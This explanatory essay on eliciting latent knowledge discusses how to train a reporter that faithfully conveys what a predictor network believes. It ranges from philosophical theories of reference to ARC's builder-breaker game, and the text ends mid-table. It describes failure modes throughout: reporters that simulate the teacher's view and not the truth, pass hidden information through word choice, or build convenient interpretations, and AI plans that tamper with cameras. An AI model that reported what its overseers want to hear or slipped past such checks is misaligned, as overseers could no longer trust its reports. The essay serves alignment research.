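A better objection to aiming for the facts is that it requires too much work. A reporter would have to do its own research to answer truthfully wherever the predictor is ignorant or mistaken. For difficult questions, that would amount to automating science, when we only wanted a translation of what the predictor had already worked out. We would also still have to solve the translation problem, because the automated scientist would have internal states of its own and we would need a reporter for those. The objection is weaker for questions that we can settle easily, for example by opening the vault. However, the vault's system considers many plans that it never carries out, and we can't inspect the outcomes of those.

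The most important objection is that a reporter that always told the truth would hide the predictor's errors. It would answer "the diamond is gone" both when the camera has been tampered with and when the predictor is mistaken. In the first case, the predictor represents the theft, and the system goes ahead because the video will look good. In the second, the predictor does not represent any problem. We would want to change what the system is rewarded for in the first case and improve the predictor in the second, but we could not tell from the reporter's answers which to do. We also need to know what an AI system thinks, including where it is wrong, to judge whether it is trying to do what it thinks we want.

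### Why the facts still matter

The owner of the diamond wants to know where the diamond is. A faithful report of the predictor's false belief could lead her to send the guards home when the diamond is already gone. Christiano and colleagues likewise want to ask about objective properties of the outside world, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. But their problem statement requires only that the system not give an answer that it clearly "knows" is worse than another one, so a false answer is acceptable if the predictor had no better one.

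The word "knowledge" combines the two targets, because we don't usually say that people know something false. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Three of them explicitly require that the belief be true, and a fourth requires that it probably be true. The fifth, as formalised there, requires only that the model have the statement in its "knowledge bank", whatever that turns out to be. The paper also surveyed about a hundred philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. So we can't use the definition of "knowledge" to decide what a reporter should aim at.

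It is clearer to separate the problem into three grades, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. *Beliefs.* The reporter answers our questions according to what the predictor believes. Where the predictor is wrong, so is the answer.
2. *Complete beliefs.* The reporter conveys everything that the predictor believes, or at least warns us when an answer leaves something out. This includes matters that nobody thought to ask about and beliefs that our vocabulary cannot express.
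3. *Complete beliefs, checked for truth.* A fact-checker also verifies that what the predictor believes is so.

Suppose the predictor represents the diamond as safe and the thief as having copied the key. A reporter of the first grade answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault. A reporter of the second grade adds that the thief has a key. If the "diamond" is a glass copy, only a reporter of the third grade would reveal it.

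Christiano and colleagues concentrate on "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to us and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. They accept that important events may occur that people have no way to ask about. They hope narrow elicitation is enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people alive and well, harder questions can wait until people are wiser. In their view, something has already gone wrong if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and well.

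The third grade leads to a regress. If we need a fact-checker because the predictor might be wrong, we may need another because the fact-checker might be wrong, and so on. In ordinary life this is not a serious problem, because a fallible check can still be useful if its errors are independent of the errors it is meant to catch. If the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as safe in 1 run out of 100, and an inspector misses 1 in 20 of those errors, an error goes undetected in only 1 run in 2,000. But a system that searches for plans that look good will favour plans that fool the inspector too, so the errors will no longer be independent.

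This is a reason to keep the reporter and the fact-checker separate. If the reporter answers "yes" and an inspector finds glass, we learn both that the diamond is gone and that the predictor missed it. A single output trained to match the inspector could at best show that the diamond was gone.

### Translating by what we can infer

Demski proposes a definition of translation that starts from an account of knowledge by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to Nozick, someone knows that p if four conditions hold:

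- p is true;
- they believe that p;
- if p were not true, they would not believe it;
- if p were true, they would believe it.

On this kind of account, knowledge is belief that tracks the truth, which again excludes a network that forecasts a diamond by default.

We can read "if p were not true" in more than one way, and Demski uses a row of dominoes to choose between the readings. The predictor sees someone push the first domino and knows that nothing will interfere with the rest, so surely it knows that the last domino will fall. If someone reached in and held the last domino up, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it has seen only the push. So if the condition is about interventions like this one, the predictor never knew that the last domino would fall.

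Demski therefore reads the condition as a statement about conditional probability. Suppose someone pushes the first domino in 500 of 1,000 runs, and the last one falls in exactly those runs. In the other 500 runs, the predictor sees no push and predicts no fall. Given that the last domino stays up, the probability that the predictor predicted a fall is zero, so it meets the condition.

We cannot check Nozick's first condition without the facts, and checking the second is the problem we set out to solve. Demski drops both and merges the other two into a requirement that the reporter's answers correlate with the facts. He then defines the correct translation. We take a probability distribution that covers events people can describe as well as every step of the predictor's computation. For any event X, such as the diamond being in the vault, the reporter should give

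P(X | trace),

where the trace is the full record of the predictor's computation, including its input.

In one version of the proposal, P is the distribution that people would arrive at by reasoning perfectly from their own view of the world. Demski admits that this is slightly absurd, since it amounts to asking idealised people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out. The advantage is that if enough thought would lead people to trust some other reporter more, their distribution already reflects that reporter's advice. But nobody knows how to calculate such a distribution. It would also have to include worlds made of quite different things from those we recognise, and specify how likely the diamond is to be in the vault in each of them, so much of the translation would have to be done in advance.

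Even with a perfect distribution, P(X | trace) can differ from what the predictor believes. Suppose the predictor gives the diamond a 95% chance of being in the vault whenever it detects a certain glint, but glass can produce the same glint, and the diamond is there in only 60% of those runs. If nothing else in the trace is relevant, P(X | trace) is 60%. The proposal treats the predictor as an instrument whose readings we correct. A commenter on Demski's essay draws a similar distinction between having knowledge and containing information, as tree rings do.

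The definition can also credit the predictor with conclusions it never computed. If the trace records how the dominoes stand, a perfect reasoner can calculate how they will fall, even if the predictor did not. The same reasoner could decode an encrypted message that the predictor had only stored. This extra information does no harm for safety. If we want to know what the predictor itself has computed, we could count only what a short, fast program can extract from the trace, for example by limiting the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. That would exclude the contents of a strongly encrypted message but not the 60%, because a very short program can detect the glint and output the corrected figure.

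The owner of the diamond would rather have the 60% figure, but anyone who wants to understand why the system chose its plan needs the 95% figure. To find it, they must know which part of the trace encodes a probability and what that probability is about. Correlation alone is a poor guide, because that part of the trace correlates better with the glint than with the diamond.

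## What makes one interpretation the intended one?

A state that tracks the diamond usually tracks several other things too. Suppose one of the predictor's activations, *u*, is high whenever the diamond is on its pedestal. In ordinary runs, *u* is also high whenever the camera picks up a certain glint, the picture contains a diamond-shaped patch, or the teacher would call the diamond safe. The intended dictionary should pair *u* with the diamond's presence on the pedestal only if *u* represents the diamond and not one of these other things. So we need to know what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

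We would usually say that the intended interpretation of our own words is the one we meant. But *u* came out of training and nobody meant anything by it, so for a network's states, "intended" has to mean something like "correct". We then need an account of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone having chosen the interpretation.

### Natural properties

Lewis looks for the missing constraint in the things that words refer to. He observes that most classes of things are arbitrary collections, and that only a few group things by objective similarities in their nature. He proposes that these few are the most eligible to be what a word refers to. G. H. Merrill, from whom he took the idea, had treated eligibility as all or nothing, but Lewis makes it a matter of degree. He ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. (A thing is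 grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does.) Physics sets the ranking, with properties such as mass and charge at the top. Other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions that links them to these.

Lewis holds that the intended interpretation best balances giving our words eligible referents with making our total theory true. Eligibility can therefore be outweighed, as it is when the word "grue" refers to grue things. He leaves the relative weight of the two vague and accepts that some interpretations will nearly tie, such as those that differ over whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. But a consistent theory is no longer almost certain to be true, because most of the interpretations that would make it true give its words referents that are too arbitrary.

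Applied to *u*, eligibility has the clear advantage of allowing the predictor to be mistaken, which an account that always chose the reading on which the predictor is right would not. A diamond is carbon with its atoms in a certain arrangement, which is a fairly short definition. "Whatever looks like a diamond to this teacher through this camera" takes much longer to define, since it involves a lens and the human visual system. If *u* is high for many diamonds and a few glass copies, the balance may therefore favour reading it as "diamond" and counting the copies as mistakes. However, a glint is also a simple physical event, so eligibility does little to help us choose between reading *u* as "diamond" and reading it as "glint".

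Lewis's balance resembles training a reporter with a penalty for complexity. But this kind of regularisation measures how complicated it is to get from the predictor's activations to an answer, whereas eligibility measures how complicated it is to define the thing referred to in physical terms. So a very simple calculation on the activations might pick out a property whose physical definition takes pages.

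The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta has asked why reference should follow this ranking. We can imagine a community that sorts things by grue-like properties, puts those at the top of its own ranking, and values theories written in such terms as highly as we value ours. Defenders of naturalness reply that facts stated in our scheme are no less objective because a rival scheme exists. Even if they are right, training favours whatever categories help to predict the video. If the vault's owner fitted a tinted lens on a certain date, the predictor could need a category that treats colours differently before and after that date, and it would then be a mistake to interpret that category as a more natural one.

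### Is every constraint just more theory?

Putnam's general reply to proposals like this one is that they are "just more theory". In the four-object world, 24 interpretations satisfied a complete description. Suppose we add to that description a predicate E for "eligible" and the sentence E(*d*), to require that the diamond be eligible. On the interpretation that moved every role to the next object, *d* names the pedestal. But we can reinterpret E along with everything else, so that it is true of the pedestal, and E(*d*) is still true. We can reinterpret "is the cause of" or "has the function of tracking" in the same way.

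Lewis answers that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. An interpretation must conform to the constraint, which is different from making a statement of it true. If the pedestal is not in fact eligible, an interpretation on which *d* names it violates the constraint, whatever the word "eligible" means on that interpretation.

A reporter illustrates the difference. We could train it to answer "yes" when we ask whether its word "diamond" refers to the right kind of state, but a reporter with the picture dictionary can learn this answer as easily as any other. Or we could reject every reporter whose "diamond" reads a state that responds to patches in the picture when there is no stone. Reinterpreting words won't get a reporter past this test, because the test is not one of the sentences it has to make true.

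Putnam can still ask what fixes the reference of "stone" when we describe the test. If we reply with another constraint, he can ask the same question about the words in that constraint. Lewis concedes that the challenger always wins under these rules. But the constraint might still be real, and might even be what gives meaning to the words we use to describe it. Lewis denies that reference is entirely up to us. He thinks the objection seems deep because we are tempted to suppose that we make a theory of reference true by deciding to speak that way, which would make the constraint just one more thing we say.

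Lampronti (2024), in *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism*, sides with Putnam and argues that a causal theory of reference faces a dilemma. Either it is an ordinary empirical theory, which we can reinterpret like any other, or it is exempt from reinterpretation and works by magic. Button has some sympathy with the charge of magic. He compares "Causal" and "Natural" to the names in folklore that give whoever knows them power over a thing.

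The dispute matters less for interpreting a network than for defending realism. Putnam's question applies to every word of every science, yet we still use those words to describe cameras and thieves. To interpret *u*, we need to choose a constraint that we can state in a language we already understand and that the states either meet or fail to meet.

### Where a state came from

One possible answer is that the history of a word's use determines what it refers to. Astronomers named the planet Neptune in 1846, and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. We refer to that planet because our use of the name goes back to that event, and we would do so even if most of what we believed about the planet were wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss a similar case from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable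 website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she has heard nothing else about him. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because her use of the name goes back to him. If "Peano" meant whoever fits her description, she would be saying something true about Gödel.

If we apply this directly to *u*, we get too many candidates. The stone helps to cause its high value, but so do the glint, the lamp above the pedestal and the electrical signal from the camera. A glass copy can also make *u* high, and if *u* represented whatever caused it, it would represent the copy correctly and could never be mistaken. *Making AI Intelligible*, a 2021 book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, instead picks out the *dominant* causal source of the information that a system associates with a name. That would exclude a rare glass copy, but not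 the lamp, which contributes to every run. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a language model starts with the same vector for "Muhammad" whichever Muhammad a text is about. If that vector's dominant source is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the related worry that history alone makes reference too thin, because it would require only a link from an output back through the training data to some object.

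History is nevertheless useful as evidence, because engineers can record a network's training in more detail than anyone has recorded the history of a language. They could try to catch each of its terms when it first appears:

1. Arrange the training data so that new kinds of thing come in at known times. For example, the first runs might show an empty vault, with diamonds appearing only later.
2. Save copies of the network throughout training.
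3. When a new kind of thing comes in, look for a state that begins to respond to it.
4. Follow that state from one copy to the next, and use earlier interpretations as evidence for later ones.

A reporter could do this work if it received the current weights and activations, the earlier copies with their interpretations, and the training data from before and after each change. The hope is to interpret the network fully while it is small or simple, then update the interpretation as the network develops. This method could also distinguish states that look alike in the finished network. Similarly, an unlabeled diagram of light bodies circling a heavy one might show the solar system or an outdated model of the atom, and knowing who drew it and why helps to tell which.

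We can't tell what *u* represents from timing alone, because the network sees its first diamonds and its first glints together. To separate the two, the engineers would have to show the network glinting glass first and diamonds later, with some difference between them that affects the video. If *u* appeared during the glass stage, that would be evidence that it represents the glint. But it might come to represent something else once the diamonds arrived, much as "awful" changed its meaning in English. A state can also form gradually across thousands of units, with no clear moment when it first appears. And the method requires control over the order of the training data, so it is of little help with a finished network whose developers mixed all the data together.

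### How a state is used

Perhaps we can interpret a state by what the network does with it, ignoring where it came from. Demski imagines someone who does mathematics as we do, except that they write "@" wherever we write "2". They conclude that 1 + 1 = @ and that @ is even, so "@" means two. According to *inferentialism*, the meaning of any term depends only on how people use it in reasoning. By this standard, *u* represents the diamond if the network uses *u* as we use "the diamond is on the pedestal", for example by lowering it after a theft and raising it again if the thief returns the diamond.

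This works well for "@" because we already know that the person is doing mathematics. Without that knowledge, the pattern of use can fit more than one subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. It follows the rule for the word "and", but it might equally be controlling a lamp. It can even follow the rule for "or". If we read 1 as "true", the gate computes "and", but if we read 0 as "true", its output is true whenever at least one input is true, so it computes "or". We can't tell from the pattern of ones and zeros alone which reading to adopt.

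The same limitation applies to larger patterns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that networks can arrange their internal states in similar ways while responding to different properties of their inputs. If two copies of the predictor guarded vaults in London and Geneva, they would use *u* in exactly the same way, but each *u* would be about the diamond in its own vault. Demski makes a similar exception for first-person words, since Alice and Bob may use "left" by the same rules and still mean different directions.

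He would therefore count observation and action as parts of use. *u* goes up when light from a particular vault reaches the camera, and the plans the system chooses because of *u* affect what happens in that vault. These connections distinguish London from Geneva. But the interpretation now depends partly on the world outside the network, so we again have to ask which outside causes and effects matter. Similarly, we would find out what the AND gate circuit is doing by checking what its wires are connected to.

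### What training selected a state to do

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping is its function, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers extended this idea to representation in living things, under the name *teleosemantics*. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply it to language models. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that the central one is the link between an internal state and what it is about. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* reports the 2026 version of their account, a state has this link if it meets two conditions:

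- it stands in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world;
- a process of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

In a network, training does the selecting. *u* would represent the diamond if it carries information about the diamond and training shaped the weights that produce *u* because this information improved the forecasts. The account allows for mistakes. When a glass copy raises *u*, the state fails to perform its function, as a faulty heart fails to pump.

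Training a model to predict video can select for a state that tracks something in the scene that the picture doesn't show. Suppose that in 1,000 runs a thief briefly stands between the camera and the pedestal, and in 500 of them he takes the stone. While he is in the way, the patch of the picture around the pedestal looks the same in every run. If a predictor tracked only that patch, its prediction of what appears when he moves would be wrong about half the time. A predictor that used the movement of his arm to keep track of the stone could be right much more often.

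*u* may still be tracking something other than the diamond. If glass copies and diamonds always lead to the same video, then tracking diamonds and tracking diamond-like objects get the same score. Training can't have favoured either, so it seems wrong to insist that *u*'s function is to track only diamonds. This would change if, in some training videos, thieves dropped what they were carrying and the glass shattered on camera. Distinguishing glass from diamond before the fall would then improve the score. On this account, we can sometimes settle what a state represents by changing the training data.

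Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet their conditions even if the models have only processed text. They think the best candidates are models that developers have also trained on people's ratings of their answers, because this training gives them the right kind of causal history. They say this does not show that the models understand anything. Ratings connect a model to more than words, but Stone and Stojnić (2026) stress in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that such training optimises for what raters prefer, and that raters often prefer agreement to correction. If the vault's teacher rewards answers that look right, a state inside the reporter may acquire the function of tracking what the teacher thinks.

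*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a standard objection to making content depend on history, which involves a being whose internal states have the same causal organisation as ours but were shaped by neither evolution nor experience. The equivalent here would be a network whose weights were randomly generated and happened to match the trained predictor's. Training never selected its *u* for anything, so on a strictly historical view its *u* would represent nothing. The same paper cites the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply that such states can acquire content once the system starts to learn from its successes and failures. Until then, the two networks would give the same forecasts for the same reasons, and anyone guarding a diamond would want to read them the same way. This suggests that for our purposes selection is mainly good evidence of what a state does.

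*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Selection can favour a state only if something downstream already uses it, so the theory assumes organised use without explaining it. This leaves a gap in explaining how representation first arises, but it matters less for interpreting a trained predictor, where later layers do use *u* and we can study how.

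### What speakers and designers intend

Most people would probably say that words mean what speakers intend them to mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a version of this view. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs are meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about it, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. They add that sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and that a speaker has to adopt one of many possible sets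 of conventions. The necessary intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the cricket bat, and that the animal concept led her to speak.

To support the second premise, they point out that a language model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the vector that enters the network. Later layers adjust each vector according to the surrounding words, so the resulting representations depend on context, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain. "Bat" can produce different states in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. It is debatable whether these states amount to two concepts, and the identical starting vector does not settle the question.

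Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case of English\* is harder to answer. In it, a community produces exactly the texts we do but means something wildly different by them. A network trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours, so they conclude that language models are not sensitive to meaning. The case applies the permutation argument to a whole community's language at once, and shows that the weights alone do not fix what the outputs mean. Causal and functional theorists already accept this, and can say that the two networks' outputs differ in meaning because their training texts came from different practices.

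The replies to the argument disagree about what could replace the model's own intentions:

- *The authors of the training data.* A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore whether language models pass on meaning in a similar way, and find a difficulty for this view in cases where a model invents a new name for a new thing.
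- *The designers.* *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the idea that a chatbot's names are connected to human chains of communication, and argues that its outputs get their reference from the intentions behind its design.
- *Public convention.* Stone and Stojnić argue that sentences can have their ordinary meaning whatever the speaker has in mind, so no intentions are needed to make a chatbot's output meaningful.

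Stone and Stojnić also explain why designers' intentions are a poor basis for interpreting chatbots. The engineers of an old-fashioned weather program decide which words should express which data. When a chatbot writes "those pieces" in a conversation about someone's essays, no engineer has decided that the phrase should refer to those essays.

Their example in favor of convention is a doctor who wants a nurse to treat Mary at 6pm. He looks at his watch, points to room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at 4pm. The nurse treats Jane at 7pm and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. This example supports the opposite conclusion from Sita's case, perhaps because other people can see where a finger points but not which sense of "bat" a speaker has chosen.

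Whoever is right, the argument is about outputs. We can decide that the reporter's answers are in English and hold it to the ordinary meaning of "diamond", but we still wouldn't know which of the predictor's states to pair the word with. Stone and Stojnić themselves stress that a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful even if it has no mental states. A designer might train a particular unit to stand for the diamond, but from that intention we would know only what the unit is supposed to represent, and we would still have to find out whether the training worked.

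### Relations without symmetries

The four-object world shows what any of these constraints would have to achieve. Its 24 interpretations survived because every word was open to reinterpretation. Suppose now that the objects already stand in some relation, and that one of our predicates must be true of exactly the pairs that stand in it. The teacher's complete description includes this predicate too. We can try three relations, one at a time:

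| Relation that we hold fixed | How the objects stand in it | Interpretations left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 24 |
| Within a metre of | Stone and pedestal; car and brick | 8 |
| Stands on | Stone on pedestal | 2 |
| Heavier than | Car, pedestal, brick, stone, from heaviest to lightest | 1 |

A permutation h is ruled out unless it is a symmetry of the relation R, meaning that R holds between *a* and *b* exactly when it holds between h(*a*) and h(*b*). "Within a metre of" has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 symmetries, because we can choose whether to exchange the two pairs and whether to swap the members of each pair. For "stands on", the stone and the pedestal must stay in place, but we can swap the car and the brick. "Heavier than" orders all four objects, so its only symmetry leaves everything in place, and only the intended interpretation remains.

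Trained networks might seem ideal for this argument because their wiring has few exact symmetries, if any. Each unit depends on others through connections of particular strengths, and because training starts from random weights, two units rarely end up with exactly the same connections. If the intended dictionary had to match relations between things in the vault with relations between states, perhaps only one dictionary would do so.

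But the argument works only once we have chosen the relation. The interpretation that moved every role to the next object violates "heavier than" but respects another ordering, in which the brick comes first, followed by the car, the stone and the pedestal. In logic this ordering is also a relation, since any set of ordered pairs is one. If we required "heavier than" to stand for it, only the scrambled interpretation would remain. We reject this ordering because we made it up, whereas weight is a real feature of the objects that affects what scales read and how hard the objects are to carry. That reason appeals to naturalness or causation, so the lack of symmetry does not replace those accounts. We now need them to settle which relations count, rather than which objects our words refer to.

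For a network, cause and effect is the obvious choice, because engineers can change one activation and see which others change. Even then, a sufficiently complicated dictionary may match the causal pattern without being the intended one. Demski also points out a problem with choosing cause and effect. In the vault, a theft causes the pedestal to be empty. But in a predictor that infers a theft from an empty pedestal, the state for the theft may depend on the state for the pedestal, the reverse of the order in the vault. Requiring the dictionary to match causes in the vault with causes in the network would then rule out the correct pairing.

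What causes a state and what the predictor uses it for can also favour different interpretations. Suppose that *u* rises whenever there is a glint, whether from diamond or glass, and that the predictor uses *u* to forecast that a dropped stone will not shatter. "Glint" is the better interpretation if we count only what makes *u* rise, but "diamond" is better if we count what the predictor uses *u* for, and any rise caused by a glass copy is then an error.

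## Can a network be trained to report what another network believes?

Even if we knew how to interpret the predictor's states correctly, we would still have to train a reporter to use that interpretation. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor's states represent. The *human simulator* gives the answer the teacher would give after watching the predicted video.

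To show how each could work, they imagine that both the predictor and the teacher reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, where each arrow points from one variable to another that depends on it. One variable might record whether a robber is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate how probable each value of the others is.

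The direct translator converts the results of the predictor's inference into the teacher's variables. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then runs the teacher's inference on them. It is a more sophisticated version of the picture dictionary. If the edge of a taped-up photo were visible, both the teacher and the simulator would detect it.

### Why both reporters earn the same reward

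Suppose a weak AI system operates the vault in 10,000 training runs. Any theft or tampering is clumsy enough that the teacher always notices, so all the teacher's answers are right.

1. The label for each run is the teacher's answer, which is also the true answer.
2. The predictor represents these simple runs correctly, so the direct translator's answer is true and matches the label.
3. The human simulator's answer matches the label because it is the teacher's answer.
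4. The reward depends only on whether answers match labels. Both reporters score 10,000 out of 10,000, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer either.

Suppose a stronger system takes over and finds a plan that ends with a perfect photo over the camera lens. The predictor represents the theft, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, as the teacher would. The two reporters disagree only where the teacher would be wrong, and those are the runs for which we wanted a reporter. Adding such runs to the training data would make things worse, because both reporters fit the existing data equally well and a single wrong label would make the human simulator fit better.

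Christiano and colleagues wrote their report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. They wanted a training strategy that works however the predictor works internally, so they treated the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which it would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, so the counterexamples show that a strategy could fail, not that it probably would.

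### Better teachers

An obvious remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the person watching the video, such as a human operator who plans the tampering herself. Suppose that people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer who happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated this observer would answer "yes", which would be an error according to the operator's label.

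But a reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would detect everything a human operator could devise and match all her labels. It would still fail if the vault's system exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

We might then use AI assistants to teach people what they are missing. Christiano and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent, but object that this could take too much computation. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to us. If so, the predictor could contain information that people could not learn with any reasonable amount of computation, and a reporter that simulated the best-informed human possible within that limit would get a perfect score.

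Their most speculative proposal is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and to have people adopt it. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the best picture might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, and the teacher would then have no way to label the runs. (Such mismatches between concepts are a separate problem.)

All three proposals are worthwhile because they reduce the number of runs in which the teacher is fooled. But they don't make training favor a network that reports what the other network believes over one that simulates the teacher, because a network can simulate a better teacher too.

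### Penalising the simulator

Since the labels cannot separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that depend on how a reporter works inside.

A penalty for complexity seems a promising way to favour a translator over a simulator, but it may fail when the predictor is large. A simulator has to contain the teacher's whole way of understanding the world, while a translator needs only a dictionary. That dictionary may grow with the predictor, though, while the simulator stays the same size. Suppose a simulator takes ten million numbers to specify. A dictionary for a small predictor might take one million, but one for a predictor that represents the room atom by atom might take twenty million, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

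Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, but it gives the translator a more lasting advantage. The translator can reuse the difficult inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do its own. This advantage matters only if the training questions require difficult inference that the simulator cannot avoid. Some difficult questions do not help, such as those that depend on reading an encrypted message, because neither reporter could answer them. Christiano and colleagues consider this the most promising of the simpler penalties and leave open whether a clever choice of training runs could make it work.

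We could also penalize reporters for reading results that the predictor computes late, since it computes the predicted video last. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips hours later. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happened. The simulator also needs the later result of whether the screen rips, because that determines what the teacher will believe.

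The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the robber controls the camera, the teacher is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will steal it is not yet settled. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine *either* the truth or the teacher's opinion will therefore read less of the predictor's computation than an honest one.

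A fourth idea is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, as a human simulator would because it needs only the video. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a translator of Chinese, whom you suspect of making things up, by secretly playing him a recording in Japanese. If he "translates" it as fluently as before, he is a fraud. But a bad reporter could check whether it is attached to the predictor it was trained with and produce nonsense if it is not. This check takes little computation if the predictor is easy to describe, as a simulation of atoms might be, because the same few laws govern every atom.

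Finally, we could compare answers across runs. If two runs are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a simulator will report tampering only in that run, which should make us suspicious. To pass, a bad reporter would have to give consistent answers across many possible runs, which might take more work than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that an efficient way to cheat exists, but they call their argument for this far from watertight.

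### What a public contest added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far, even if the judges then found another.

One group of proposals used continuity. Suppose that the robber's screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and that the time halves with each later attempt. By the tenth, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames. Hardly anything in the world has changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator's answer stays the same, while the simulator's jumps from "gone" to "safe". We could penalise such jumps if we could measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is how much the predictor's states have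 changed, but this could fail because a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also jump.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's states. A simulator's answers contain only what the teacher could work out, so they should be less useful. But a bad reporter can pass hidden information to the second system through its choice of words. Even if we allow only "yes" and "no", it can encode information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as questions about what is happening on the far side of the moon.

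ARC argues that a simulator could be hard to recognise from its workings, even though it must contain something that predicts people. The reporter could contain a scrambled version of this computation, and adapting it to any other purpose would be as hard as building a new one. Such a reporter would be strange, and ordinary training might never produce it, but the possibility of one would rule out the guarantee that ARC wanted.

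### Wrong answers that use the predictor's states

We could try to exclude simulators by requiring the reporter to base its answers on what the predictor represents, not only on the video. However, two kinds of bad reporter could still meet this requirement.

A *second-hand simulator* relies on the predictor's own model of people. Suppose guards watch the vault on a monitor, and the predictor must forecast whether they will walk into view. It may then have a state that represents the guards as believing that the diamond is safe. A reporter could pair "the diamond is in the vault" with this state. It would then accurately report the belief that the predictor attributes to the guards instead of the predictor's own belief, and it would agree with the teacher whenever the same picture fooled both the guards and the teacher.

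This cannot happen if the predictor has no model of people. If it has one, we could penalise reporters that rely heavily on a small part of the predictor. That would fail if the predictor's knowledge of people were spread throughout the network, or if the reporter also read many other states and ignored them.

An *interpretation-building reporter* first works out which answer the teacher wants, then looks for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes this answer true. Suppose the predictor represents the stone as being in a van and the pedestal as being in the vault. The teacher wants to hear that the diamond is in the vault, so the reporter lets "diamond" refer to the pedestal. If the teacher also wants to hear that the diamond is shiny, the reporter lets "shiny" apply to the pedestal. By the completeness theorem, such an interpretation exists for any consistent set of answers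 if the predictor has enough states. The reporter can use a different interpretation in the next run.

A reporter that outputs only "yes" or "no" doesn't need to build an interpretation, because it already has the answer. A penalty on computation would remove this step and leave an ordinary simulator. The danger is more serious if we ask the reporter to justify its answers by pointing to the states that make them true. An interpretation-building reporter could always do so, and its justification would be true under the interpretation it had built. Asking for justifications is therefore useful only if we can independently check that the reporter points to the right states.

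### The impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues replace these stories with proofs. They use causal influence diagrams, which add an agent to a causal diagram. Circles stand for features of the world, squares for the agent's decisions, and rhombuses for its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding.

One of their examples is an agent that judges whether code is correct. Let Y be whether a piece of code is correct, D the agent's answer, and E a human engineer's verdict. The agent earns 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise, so arrows run from D and E to the reward. When the bugs are obvious, the engineer in effect observes Y, so an arrow runs from Y to E. This arrow disappears when the bugs are subtle, because the engineer has to guess.

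Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 pieces of code that the engineer judges correctly. It later sees 100 pieces with subtle bugs that it recognises but the engineer does not. The agent might give its own best guess about the code, or it might be what Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator* and give its best guess about the engineer's verdict.

| Agent | Matches the engineer in training | Matches the engineer on subtle bugs | Right about subtle bugs |
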